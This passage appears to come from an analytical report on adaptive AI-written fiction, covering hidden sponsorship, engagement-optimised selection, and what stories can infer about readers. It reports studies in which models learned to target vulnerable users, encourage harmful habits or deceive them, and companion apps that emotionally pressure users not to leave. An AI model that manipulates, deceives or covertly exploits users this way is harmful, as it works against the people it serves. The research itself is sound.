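| Tea | Yes, unless the reader knows about the payment | Probably: affection for Pell replaces reasons to buy tea | The company's intent is plain; harm may be small |

Hidden purpose best separates ordinary fiction from the other two cases, but requiring full intent seems too strict for software that learns from sales. Carroll and colleagues mention a weaker standard from the philosopher Marcia Baron, who thinks a manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to reach it. Her standard fits a company that optimises for sales and never checks which scenes lead to purchases.

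### Testing the argument

The case against the loneliness version is usually some form of this argument:

1. Dana cannot see what the system changed for her.
2. The change draws on one of her weaknesses.
3. The change serves someone else's aim.
4. So Dana is manipulated.

Premise 1 is true of nearly every adaptive story, including the suspense version, so it proves very little by itself. It matters more whether Dana can see why the system made the change. A vague line about "stories shaped for you" would let her guess that some details are hers, but she would naturally assume the company was trying to please her. It is also hard to check what a reader realised. Carroll and colleagues point out that people can be wrong about how a system works, and that asking them whether it influenced them may itself prompt a yes.

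Premise 2 depends on distinguishing a weakness from a taste. Victor's love of puzzles is a taste, but a company could use it much as it uses Dana's loneliness, by charging him for the solution at eleven at night. Susser and colleagues separate weaknesses that all people share from those that come with a person's social position or particular history, and argue that online influence is distinctive because it can reach the personal ones. However, the system has only recorded that Dana replies quickly when a character is in trouble. If she is not lonely and just types quickly, premise 2 is false, even though the company has behaved in the same way.

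It's also unclear whether the argument needs premise 2. *Online Manipulation* treats hiddenness as the only strictly necessary condition, with targeting and exploiting weaknesses as ways to make hidden influence effective. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, published the same year by the same three philosophers, includes all three in its definition of online manipulation. The Corran tea placement could work on readers who have no special weakness beyond being fond of Pell, so it is manipulation under the first definition but doubtful under the second.

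Premise 3 is true of all commercial fiction. Writers used cliffhangers to sell the next instalment long before software could model each reader, and most readers don't mind, because a writer who wants to sell and a reader who wants a good story mostly want the same thing. The premise becomes a concern when those aims conflict. A reasonable test is whether the system would have picked the same scene if the sale had been worth nothing. Pell's plea might pass, since it could be a good ending on its merits, but the flask of Corran probably wouldn't.

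The conclusion goes slightly too far even if the premises hold. As Susser and colleagues note, "manipulated" implies that the attempt worked. If Dana reads Pell's plea and is unmoved, nobody has manipulated her. Velez and colleagues got weak results from hidden political persuasion, which suggests this could happen often. But Dana has still encountered what Susser and colleagues call a manipulative practice, a strategy that a reasonable person should expect to manipulate people. An outsider can judge a practice from the design of the system, without knowing how it affected Dana's thinking.

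The repaired argument would therefore be that the company alters the story for a purpose Dana has no reason to suspect, and either knows or doesn't care that the alteration works because she is lonely. That is manipulative whether or not she pays. The suspense version isn't manipulative, but the tea version is, even without the loneliness, because the payment is hidden.

### Consent to fiction

The most serious objection to this argument is that novelists have always influenced their readers without explaining how. The interactive drama system by Wu and colleagues, discussed earlier, gives its writing model three techniques drawn at random from a list of six that includes suspense, twists and irony. No reader wants to be told that a twist is coming. If using such techniques without disclosing them were manipulation, all good fiction would be manipulative. People who open a thriller have also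 chosen to be influenced in this way.

Someone who agrees to be moved by a story has not agreed to be profiled or sold to, because consent covers only what a person could reasonably expect. A reader who starts a mystery agrees to be misled about the murderer, but not to let the service record when they sleep or let a tea company decide whom the detective trusts.

Knowing that brands pay for some details in a story doesn't tell a reader which ones to discount. A defender of the company would therefore be only partly right to say that people who grow up with adaptive serials may come to assume that Pell's flask is paid for, just as filmgoers know that brands pay to appear in films. Susser and colleagues would resist the comparison with film, because they list brands that appear casually in films among the ways marketers work on people's desires. They also think society has tolerated some advertising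 practices for too long.

The reply is much weaker when nobody is selling anything. A friend telling a ghost story also watches the listeners' faces and adjusts. If the system uses Dana's loneliness only to write scenes that she finds moving, the complaint is mainly about privacy. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) counts user autonomy among the possible benefits of personalised language models, provided that people control how the system uses their data. It also distinguishes preferences that users state from traits that a system infers, and doesn't assume that fitting a model to someone gives them what they would endorse on reflection. An app that showed Dana her user model and let her delete "lives alone" would have a far better claim to her consent than one that only mentioned personalisation in its terms of service.

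### How a sponsor gets into the plot

Advertising is the clearest case because there is little doubt about intent. A brand pays a company, and both know what the payment is for.

Wu and Bao (2025), in *Advertising in AI systems*, distinguish static advertisements, which look the same to every viewer and sit beside the content, from generative ones, which change the content itself. In their notation, a system takes a user's request $x$, gathers information $z$ and writes an output $y$. A generative advertisement is an output written when part of $z$ came from a sponsor. They sketch how this could work in practice:

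1. The user sends a request.
2. The system retrieves the information it needs. At the same time it calls an advertising service, which picks a sponsor, possibly by auction.
3. The system adds the sponsor's text to the model's input.
4. The model writes one response from all of it.

In *Low Water*, the reader would see only the scene, while the sponsor's text would be in the prompt with the plot summary and the user model. That text might read, "Pell drinks Corran tea. She offers it to people she trusts."

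A sponsor could also pay at the selection step, without adding anything to the prompt. If $f(p, y_i)$ is the score for how well a continuation suits the reader, the company could choose

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y_i} \left[ f(p, y_i) + \lambda\, b(y_i) \right],$$

where $b$ is 1 if the continuation features the brand and 0 if it doesn't, and $\lambda$ is the value the company puts on a placement. Suppose the best scene without tea scores 7.4 and the best scene with tea scores 7.1. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the tea scene wins by 7.6 to 7.4, so Dana gets a scene that the company's own scorer rates as worse for her. Setting $\lambda$ to zero and running the selection again on the same candidates would show what the sponsor changed. That is the earlier test for premise 3, and the company could run it easily. Dana can't.

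Wu and Bao propose allowing advertising to reduce an output's usefulness, as long as the output keeps at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the usefulness it would have without advertising. The tea scene scores 96% of the alternative, so it would pass at $\alpha = 0.95$. They also want systems to record which source contributed to each piece of the output. They warn that if a company trains its model on users' reactions to sponsored outputs without marking them as sponsored, the model may go on favouring the brand after the contract ends.

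Ordinary product placement, such as a brand of coffee in a film, is the same for everyone, and a critic can pause on the frame. In an adaptive story, the brand, the moment and the character holding it can all depend on the reader, and a second run may not reproduce them. The product can also become part of a character. *BrandFusion* (2026), a method for putting brands into AI-generated video, gives its planning model a list of approaches that includes having people in the scene use, wear or hold the product, and making the brand reflect their lifestyle or values. Unlike a film detective, Pell can also answer questions about the product. If Dana types, "What's in the flask?", she gets a sales conversation with a character she likes. Louis Rosenberg, a technology entrepreneur, warned about this early on in a guest column for VentureBeat, comparing such systems to a salesperson who adjusts the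 pitch as the customer raises doubts. His column was opinion, but experiments have since tested parts of it.

### Whether people notice

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran the first substantial experiment, reported in *GenAI Advertising* and later published as *Ads that Talk Back*. They built a chatbot that inferred each user's interests, demographics and personality from the conversation, picked a brand connected to the topic and worked it into the reply. The 179 participants, all in the United States, thought they were assessing the chatbot's personality. They used it for writing and planning tasks, such as a story, a meal plan or a cover letter. One group saw no advertisements, another saw unlabelled ones, and a third saw ones with a small "Sponsored" link beneath the reply. Half of each group used GPT-4o and half the older GPT-3.5.

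Between 67% and 88% of participants in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were advertisements. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link didn't notice it. With GPT-4o, people rated the chatbot with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than the one without any, partly because some mistook the product links for references. Each version had only about 30 users, so the differences in ratings are weak evidence. The finding that people failed to recognise advertising is more convincing, because these chatbots advertised whenever a reply was even remotely relevant, and a commercial service could advertise much less often.

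The chatbot put Marvel into a story that one participant was writing. When asked about brands, the participant said the chatbot had mentioned Marvel but "it didn't seem like it was trying to make me like" it, and that the mention was relevant. This is one anecdote, and Marvel is unusually easy to fit into fiction, but it suggests why stories could hide advertising well. Readers may wonder why a brand appears in a list of recommendations, but in a story the plot can explain its presence. Another participant, a teacher, asked for help with a cover letter and got a first-person paragraph about using the design tool Canva for creative hobbies. The advertisement had become part of how the teacher described themselves, which is close to what Corran buys when Pell carries its flask.

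In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, a fifth of which were randomly made sponsored titles. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books first, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. With a chatbot told to promote them, 61.2% did, and only 22.3% of that group reported any bias. When the chatbot was also told to hide the promotion, 40.7% still chose a sponsored book and 14.6% reported bias.

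The persuasion seemed to work largely by making the alternatives sound dull. Users picked sponsored books more often when the chatbot attached caveats to competing books or described them flatly. This is a correlation, because the chatbots chose their own tactics. A story could easily do the same to a product, for example by having the prime suspect drink a rival brand of tea.

The harm to these shoppers was probably small. They chose their book over a $1 bonus about as often as people in the other groups, and when the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs was only about 5 percentage points lower. But the books were free, and the sponsored ones were picked at random from titles that already matched the request. A real sponsor might be selling something worse or more expensive. The participants had also come to choose a product and did so within minutes,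 whereas Dana would come across the tea while thinking about a murder and might buy some a week later. Salvi and colleagues don't show whether the influence would last that long, or whether being absorbed in a plot would make her even less likely to notice it.

### What labels achieve

Whether a label works depends heavily on what it discloses. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, August 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to the same chatbot, which argued for a policy and had instructions to conceal its goal. People who saw no label moved 12.6 points towards the policy on a 100-point scale, and people who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label moved 13.1. A third group moved 6.3 points after seeing the same label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

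The plain label failed because at least 98% of every group already knew they were talking to an AI. Readers of *Low Water* would also learn almost nothing new from it, because they know that software writes the story but not who is paying for the tea to appear in it.

The book experiment is less encouraging about disclosing sponsorship. Salvi and colleagues warned one group that the chatbot would promote certain books and tagged each one "Sponsored", and 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without the warning. The difference could be chance, but the label may also have had an effect. A rough calculation from their standard errors gives a range from a 12.5-point drop to a 1-point rise. The comparison is also a little less secure because the two groups took part in separate studies a few weeks apart.

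The form of the disclosure may explain why it halved the influence in one experiment and barely reduced it in the other. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the tag as a fact about the book but didn't connect it to how the chatbot was talking. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants read the chatbot's instructions, which are harder to ignore. But the stakes also differed, and people may defend their opinion of a policy more firmly than their choice among free novels. Knowing the purpose doesn't always help. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), an experiment with 2,610 people, explicit warnings that a chatbot was prone to flattery slightly lowered trust in it but did not reduce its influence.

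The position of an advertisement also matters. In *LLMAdBench* (September 2026), Ai, Liu and colleagues took 258 conversations, each with a chatbot's answer, and inserted the same short advertisement before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. Each version appeared with and without a "Sponsored" marker. People compared the versions in pairs on six questions, such as which read more naturally and which they preferred overall, making 18,576 judgements in total.

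Ai and colleagues turned the overall preferences into a score for each position, with the four scores adding up to one. If $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the scores of two positions, then among readers who prefer one of them (and ignoring the order in which they saw the two), the share who choose A is

$$\frac{v_A}{v_A + v_B}.$$

Without a label, an advertisement placed late in the answer scored 0.352 and one placed after the answer scored 0.281, so about 56% preferred it inside. With a label, the late placement scored 0.252 and the placement after the answer scored 0.364, so about 59% preferred it outside. Readers seem to tolerate an advertisement within the text until they know it is an advertisement.

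This is awkward for stories. A 25-word advertisement can move to the end of an answer, but the flask in Pell's hand is no longer a product placement if it is taken out of the scene. The company could list its sponsors after the episode, as films do in their credits, but by then the reader has already read about the tea. It would be cleaner to keep the advertisement out of the plot and run it between episodes. Ai and colleagues cite OpenAI and Perplexity as taking a similar approach with their chatbots, leaving the answer unchanged and adding the advertisement separately.

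### The cost in immersion

None of these experiments measured narrative transportation, so nobody knows how much a sponsorship label would spoil a story. *LLMAdBench* doesn't settle it either, because its participants compared positions for advertisements, not a labelled advertisement with the same one unlabelled. Indirect evidence suggests the effect would be modest. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants rated the chatbot about 5 points colder out of 100 after seeing its instructions. The warnings about flattery made people slightly less willing to return to the chatbot (by 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations). *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises research in which identical texts got much worse ratings with an "AI" label than with a "Human" one, though readers of an AI serial have presumably accepted that already. However, *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports a small survey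 of 48 people and concludes that users will tolerate advertisements in AI answers only if companies disclose them clearly, take responsibility for them and fit them to the context. Hiding advertisements could therefore harm a company more than labelling them, once readers find out.

Disclosure probably conflicts with immersion to some extent. People who read the chatbot's instructions argued back more, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, which may partly explain why the disclosure worked. But in theory, absorbed readers argue back less. If that is right, a label that protects Dana from the tea advertising must pull her out of the story at least a little. A card before the episode might reduce this problem by naming the sponsor and listing the company's instructions to Pell without interrupting the scenes. The fiction and journalism labels in Green and Brock's experiment made little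 difference, which is mildly reassuring about immersion but also suggests that readers may soon forget such a card. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that people may get used to a disclosure they see repeatedly, which is a serious problem for a nightly serial.

Readers may also look for disclosure where the designers didn't put it. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, only about four people clicked the "Sponsored" link, while roughly 18 asked the chatbot about the advertising. One participant complained that it had denied being paid to advertise. Dana would probably ask Pell, but a detective who stays in character wouldn't know about a sponsorship contract. *Low Water* would need a rule that it steps outside the story to answer questions about payment truthfully.

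## Stories tuned to keep people using them

A company with no sponsors still has a reason to distort a story, because it usually earns more from readers who stay. If it scores possible continuations by whether past readers kept reading, the system will gradually come to favour whatever kept them reading, even if nobody writes a manipulative line.

### The Chai experiments

The clearest public description of the method, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), is now old. The researchers worked on the Chai app, where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. They started with a small language model, GPT-J, and trained it further on novels and other literature, because training on ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland.

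They then needed to know which replies were engaging. Paying people to rank them would have been slow, so they took labels from what users did. In the simplest version, a reply got the label $y = 1$ if the user sent another message and $y = 0$ if the conversation stopped there. A second, much smaller model learned from millions of these labels to estimate

$$R(r) = P(y = 1 \mid r, h),$$

where $r$ is a candidate reply and $h$ is the recent conversation. Each time a user wrote something, the chatbot generated $N$ replies (usually four) and showed the one with the highest $R$. This is the selection step described earlier, with the chance of another message as the score.

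The main live test assigned a separate group of at least 10,000 new users to each version of the scorer and followed them for 30 days. The table compares each group with users whose chatbot had no scorer.

| What the scorer predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user replies | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
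| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These gains are relative, so if 10 users in 100 would have been active on day 30 anyway, a 30% gain raises that to 13. Separate tests measured only conversation length, mostly over 12 hours. The abstract gives the largest gain as 70%, but the best result for the scorer alone in the main text is 51%.

The reply scorer that lengthened conversations most was the worst at bringing users back. Choosing replies that users were unlikely to reject retained about twice as many extra users as choosing replies they were likely to answer. Measures of engagement can therefore conflict, and a company that wants loyal readers has some reason not to maximise session length.

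Choosing among 16 replies instead of four lengthened conversations by about another 14%, but each extra second of waiting cost about 3%.

### Why a cliffhanger beats a resolution

Suppose *Low Water* has generated four endings for tonight's chapter. For each, the table shows the estimated chance that an average reader goes straight on to the next chapter, the chance that Dana does, and the chance that Dana would say the next morning that she was glad of how she spent the evening. All the numbers are invented.

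| Ending | Average reader goes on | Dana goes on | Dana is glad next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pell finds the missing page and names the culprit | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Pell finds the page, but one line is in another hand | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Pell reaches for the page and someone locks her in | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Pell, alone, asks the reader not to leave | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.40 |

A system that scores endings for the average reader will choose the one where Pell is locked in over the one that reveals the culprit. It records a 1 when someone goes on to the next chapter and a 0 when they close the app, whether from satisfaction or boredom. Many people who learn who the culprit is will close the app satisfied. More will go on if Pell is locked in, because only the next chapter tells them what happens. The system therefore favours cliffhangers without needing a concept of them.

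Sending another chat message takes seconds, while reading another chapter of a serial takes ten minutes, so the Chai percentages don't predict how much longer people would read. The labels would have the same flaw for serials, because neither system can distinguish users who leave satisfied from those who leave bored.

### What Meta has published

Meta has been unusually open about engagement as a goal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated aim was to improve the "breadth" and "depth" of engagement. Breadth is roughly how regularly people use the characters, and depth is how much they use them once they start. In week-long live tests, seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

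The main reward came from trained annotators who judged which of two replies was more engaging. Meta also tested signals from users and kept two for choosing training examples: a thumbs-up, and whether the person continued the conversation within ten minutes. The second is close to Chai's label.

An earlier Meta project, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), trained a chatbot on a different signal, heart-shaped "love" reactions from users. The most strongly trained version earned 28% more of them, with the largest increases in uses such as role-play and companionship. But people often leave a heart as they sign off, so the model learned to end conversations. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model asked about half as many follow-up questions. Training on users' reactions therefore doesn't always prolong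 use, because the result depends on what people are doing when they react.

The signals can also reward things that have little to do with good fiction. *Unveiling the Secrets of Engaging Conversations* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared 53 pairs of models on a role-play platform in 2023 and found that the models that retained more users wrote longer turns. How faithfully a model played its character made little difference to retention.

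### A separate score for each reader

Chai's scorer saw only the recent conversation, so it knew little about who was talking. An adaptive story can add the user model $p$:

$$R(r, p) = P(y = 1 \mid r, h, p).$$

When the score depends on the reader, a system can gain from learning tricks that work on only a few people. Suppose one reader in ten resembles Dana and continues after Pell's plea with probability 0.79, while the others continue with probability 0.38. The average is $0.1 \times 0.79 + 0.9 \times 0.38 \approx 0.42$, which is lower than the locked door's average. With a score for each reader, the plea scores 0.79 for Dana, against 0.70 for the locked door, so the system uses it for her, though most other readers never see it.

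Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced this kind of targeting in a simulation, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users talked to the chatbot as if to a therapist, and some of them approved when it encouraged a harmful habit. Even when only 2% of users responded this way, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits and to behave properly with everyone else. It could distinguish these users by cues in their background, even when the background did not describe them as gullible.

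The obvious fixes worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety data barely reduced harmful replies in the therapy setting, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out bad examples helped more, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler tactics. For example, a booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of travelling.

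The users in this experiment were language models, their conversations lasted one or two turns, and the reward was for approval rather than time spent. The experiment shows that targeting can emerge without anyone intending it, but it does not measure how often this happens with real readers. Williams and colleagues expect training a separate model for each user to make the problem worse.

### Narrowing and flattery

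Some side effects of giving a system a model of its user appear even when the system isn't rewarded for engagement. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models with no personal information, with a user profile, with retrieved memories of past chats, and with both profile and memories. On average, personal context worsened the models' scores by 45.9% for including irrelevant personal details, 41.7% for leaving out useful options, and 61.7% for flattery.

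The second measure is the most relevant to stories. Wang and colleagues collected the answers that models gave to many different people, marked which options would be useful to a particular person, and checked how many of those the person received. GPT-5.4 gave 87% of the useful options without a profile and 34% with one. These figures count only options marked as useful to that person, not those a personalised answer ought to leave out.

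The profile increased both irrelevant details and flattery. Memory alone had almost no effect on irrelevant details and a smaller effect on flattery. Reversing the preference stated in a profile made 94.8% of the flattering answers in that test switch sides.

Other language models did most of the scoring in these tests, although human checkers agreed with them in 84% to 90% of sampled cases. The tests used questions and requests for advice, and some of the same behaviour would be harmless or even welcome in fiction. Pell can like Victor, for example, but if Victor types a wrong theory about the harbourmaster and the system makes it true without telling him, it spoils the puzzle he asked for in order to flatter him. Narrowing could also reinforce itself. If Dana mostly sees stories about lonely men in empty buildings, the system collects little evidence that she would have enjoyed one about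 a boat race.

Asking the models to consider first whether the personal information was necessary reduced the superficial problem of irrelevant details more than the deeper problem of options that weren't useful. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant details rose from 16 to 91 out of 100, but its share of useful options rose only from 31% to 39%.

### When users say goodbye

Companion apps are a more visible example of software trying to keep people using it. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user who chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of these farewells were met with an emotional appeal. The appeals included complaints that the user was leaving too soon, pleas, and role-play of grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, a wellness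 service called Flourish, made no such appeals.

The audit doesn't show where the appeals came from. Developers may have asked for them, engagement training may have produced them, or the models may have been imitating clingy characters in fiction. Chai, whose researchers had published the engagement method, had the lowest rate of the five at 13.5%, and PolyBuzz had the highest at 59%. This is weak evidence against engagement training being the only cause, although Chai may have changed its methods since 2023.

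De Freitas and colleagues then tested the appeals on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then sent a farewell. When it replied with a plain goodbye, they stayed for 16 seconds on average. When it replied "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.23. In a second experiment, the line worked equally well after only five minutes of chat.

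In that second experiment, the line raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 but didn't change how much fun people expected continuing to be. The questions didn't cover whether people enjoyed the extra minutes. People may also have stayed partly out of politeness, which isn't a reason to keep reading a book.

In a further experiment, people read the farewells and judged the company. Pleading and threats made them much more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others, but the "one more thing" line did not. This is the most important result for a serial, because complaints and cancellations might push a company to remove Pell's plea, but probably not the locked door.

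### Enjoyment or loss of control

None of this shows that longer use is bad for people. Irvine and colleagues assume that users who find a chatbot captivating will talk for longer and come back, and that must often be true. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about Character.AI, people describe using the service to develop characters, get past writer's block and play out alternative plots from shows they like. Two hours spent this way could be very enjoyable. Novels also keep people up late, and few readers think this harmed them.

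A novel has limits that an adaptive serial lacks. Its author writes the same cliffhangers for everyone and can't change them when a particular reader loses interest. The novel also ends, and the reader can see how many pages are left. These differences make overuse of adaptive serials more likely, but they don't prove that it happens.

The correlational evidence is inconclusive. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) linked heavier use of companion chatbots to lower well-being later, indirectly through continued use, but the associations were tiny (0.02 to 0.03) and it found no significant direct link. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations ran more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, but infatuated people would probably write more anyway.

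Separating how much people like something from how much they want it gives better evidence. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity so that some versions sought a relationship with the user and others avoided one, and randomly assigned people to versions.

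At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had fallen to 4 points. Yet these versions made people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and that difference grew over the month. They also increased people's desire for future AI companionship, but had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

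For 45.2% of participants, liking and wanting rose together, which looks like ordinary enjoyment. For 23.0%, wanting rose while liking fell. Random changes in ratings would produce some cases of this second pattern, so the comparison between versions is more reliable. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed this pattern. Kirk and colleagues do not equate this pattern with clinical addiction.

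They also varied whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations. People easily noticed the memory, but it made the chatbot no more likeable or engaging. Remembering details about a reader may therefore do little to keep them reading unless the system is also trained, with a reward, to use those details. A reader of *Low Water* would worry about training on each person's behaviour, which the study did not do.

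A similar trial of a serial could ask readers before each session how long they meant to read, end episodes at random with a cliffhanger or a resolution, and ask the next day whether they were glad they had continued. If cliffhangers lengthen sessions and readers are just as glad, they probably enjoyed the extra time. If readers read longer than they planned, regret it, and do the same the next night, that would be evidence of lost control. Letting readers turn off cliffhangers would be another useful test, since people who enjoy the suspense would leave them on.

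### Changing the reward

The simplest remedy is a natural stopping point. *Low Water* could resolve one question in each episode, wait for the reader to ask for the next, and say goodbye when the reader does. Flourish's replies suggest that this last change is feasible. A pause between episodes won't help much if the selection step still chooses a cliffhanger just before it, so the rule has to cover how each episode ends as well as how the next one starts.

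The company could also reward what readers think later. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for language models optimised for well-being, points out that standard training relies on judgements from a single session, which favour replies that feel good at the time. If *Low Water* gave equal weight to whether Dana goes on and whether she is glad the next morning, the page with a line in different handwriting would score highest, at 0.64, ahead of the locked door at 0.625 and the plea at 0.595, and Dana would still have a mystery to return to the next day.

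That reward has practical problems. Most people won't answer a question every morning, and those who have quit in disgust won't answer at all. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals are much harder to predict from a single reply. A system could also learn to get better answers without giving people better evenings, for example by having Pell thank Dana warmly for her company. Simulations by Williams and colleagues give good reason to expect this with any feedback that users can be talked into giving.

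It may be safer to keep users' later reflections out of training and use them as a warning sign. Meta already does something similar with its own scores. The twelfth version of its model beat the previous one in 70.7% of comparisons by a scorer trained on user traffic, but depth of use fell by 2.9% in the live test. Nie and colleagues concluded that the model had overfitted to the scorer, and they became suspicious of unusually high scores. The operator of a serial could be similarly suspicious when use rises but next-day satisfaction falls, and withdraw the version responsible.

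A company could also use the user model only to match taste, and score engagement across all readers. In the example, that alone would stop Dana from getting the plea, because the plea fails with most people. It would not remove the locked door, which works on nearly everyone, so the company would also need to limit unresolved endings.

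## What the story learns about its reader

A company that adapts stories only to match a reader's taste still has to build a model of that reader. The records behind the model can expose the reader even if the story never manipulates anyone, because a thief can steal them, an employee can read them, and the company can sell what it has inferred about the reader.

### Four kinds of data

*Low Water* handles four kinds of data about Dana:

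- Supplied data is what she knowingly gives: an email address, a request for ghost stories without gore, perhaps a photograph.
- Behavioural data is what she does: when she opens the app, where she pauses, which scenes she abandons or asks to have rewritten, and what she types to Pell.
- Inferred data is what the system concludes, such as that she works shifts and lives alone.
- Revealed data is what the finished story gives away. A friend who picked up Dana's phone and read a month of episodes about lonely people in empty buildings could guess what the system had guessed.

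Dana can decide what information to give the app, and she probably realises that it stores what she types. But she can't see what the app infers about her unless the company shows her, and she may never think of the story as a record of herself.

### What a dozen choices could suggest

Suppose *Low Water* often lets readers tell Pell what to do next. Over a few weeks, Dana might make choices like these:

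| What Dana does | What the system might guess | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steers Pell away from the hospital three times | Dana has been seriously ill | Hospital scenes bore her |
| Keeps Pell talking to a female ferry pilot | Dana is attracted to women | The pilot has the best lines |
| Sides with the striking dockers | Dana is on the political left | The harbour company is obviously the villain |

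Each choice is weak evidence, but weak evidence adds up. Say 5% of readers have some trait, and people with it are 1.3 times as likely as others to make each of twelve particular choices. If the choices are independent, a reader who makes all twelve has odds of

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times 1.3^{12} \approx 1.23,$$

or a probability of about 55%. Independence is a generous assumption, because several choices might all reflect a liking for the ferry pilot. If the twelve carry only as much information as four independent ones, the probability is about 13%. A company might act even on that, since a badly aimed scene or advertisement costs it almost nothing.

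*Attribute Inference from Interactive Targeted Ads* (2026) examines the same kind of accumulation in advertising, using synthetic users. The advertiser knows whom each advertisement targets and sees who responds, and a long enough history can support guesses about things those people never disclosed. A serial could seek out such information deliberately, because the system writes the choices readers are given. For example, it could put a hospital in Thursday's episode and use Dana's choices there to guess whether Dana has been ill.

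### How accurate the guesses are

Attribute inference means deducing a fact that someone has not stated. Language models are good at it when people write freely about their lives. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users. GPT-4 did best, getting 85.5% of its first guesses right. It scored 97.8% for sex, 86.2% for location, 78.3% for age and 62.5% for income. In one of the paper's examples, a commuter's complaint about waiting for a "hook turn" suggests Melbourne, a city particularly associated with the manoeuvre. After commercial software had removed place names and similar details, GPT-4 still got about 55% of locations right.

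The researchers couldn't ask the Reddit users to confirm their personal details, so they labelled the profiles themselves from the comments and kept only the labels they were fairly sure of. They also chose forums where people tend to mention personal facts. The 85.5% therefore measures agreement with those labels, for users whose comments contained clues about them.

In September 2026, *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) replicated the 2023 study with better labels. It reran the 2023 method with GPT-4o on 208 Reddit users who had displayed their age or sex on the site, after filtering out comments that disclosed it directly. The method got 92.1% of these attributes right. Users had written about 450 comments each on average, but Khan and colleagues' own method, which was somewhat less accurate at 84.6%, traced a typical guess to about 3% of a person's comments. From those comments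 alone, a model could recover the attribute 52% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of random comments.

In *Low Water*, Victor's long theories are the text most like a Reddit history. If he once explains that he learned to read tide tables in the navy, the system could learn more about him from that line than from months of his choices. Dana's short replies give it less information.

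Health seems much harder to infer. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) analysed the histories of 766 people who had also completed a questionnaire about depressive symptoms. Given one person with at least moderate symptoms and one without, the best classifier scored the person with symptoms higher 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the people it flagged, 34% had at least moderate symptoms, compared with about 25% if people were flagged at random.

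People with more symptoms had 14.2% of their ChatGPT conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7% for the others. But Sehgal and colleagues point out that shift work could also explain late use. Dana, for example, reads after midnight because of shift work.

The evidence from play is weaker still. *Modeling Player Personality Factors from In-Game Behavior and Affective Expression* (Habibi, Pfau and Seif El-Nasr, 2023) compared personality questionnaires with an hour of play by each of 62 people in a modified version of the role-playing game *Fallout: New Vegas*. The best model explained about a third of the variation in openness to experience, and the researchers could not predict some other traits at all. They tested on a fifth of the players, roughly a dozen people, and reported the most successful of many predictions, so even the good results may be due to chance. An earlier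 analysis of data from the same game, which the paper summarises, identified players' gender correctly 37.5% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

People's tastes can reveal sensitive information about them. *From Beats to Breaches* (2026), a study of music playlists, cites earlier research in which Facebook Likes alone accurately predicted sexual orientation and political leaning. Story choices may be less reliable evidence, because a Like is usually sincere, whereas a reader might choose the cruel option just to see what happens.

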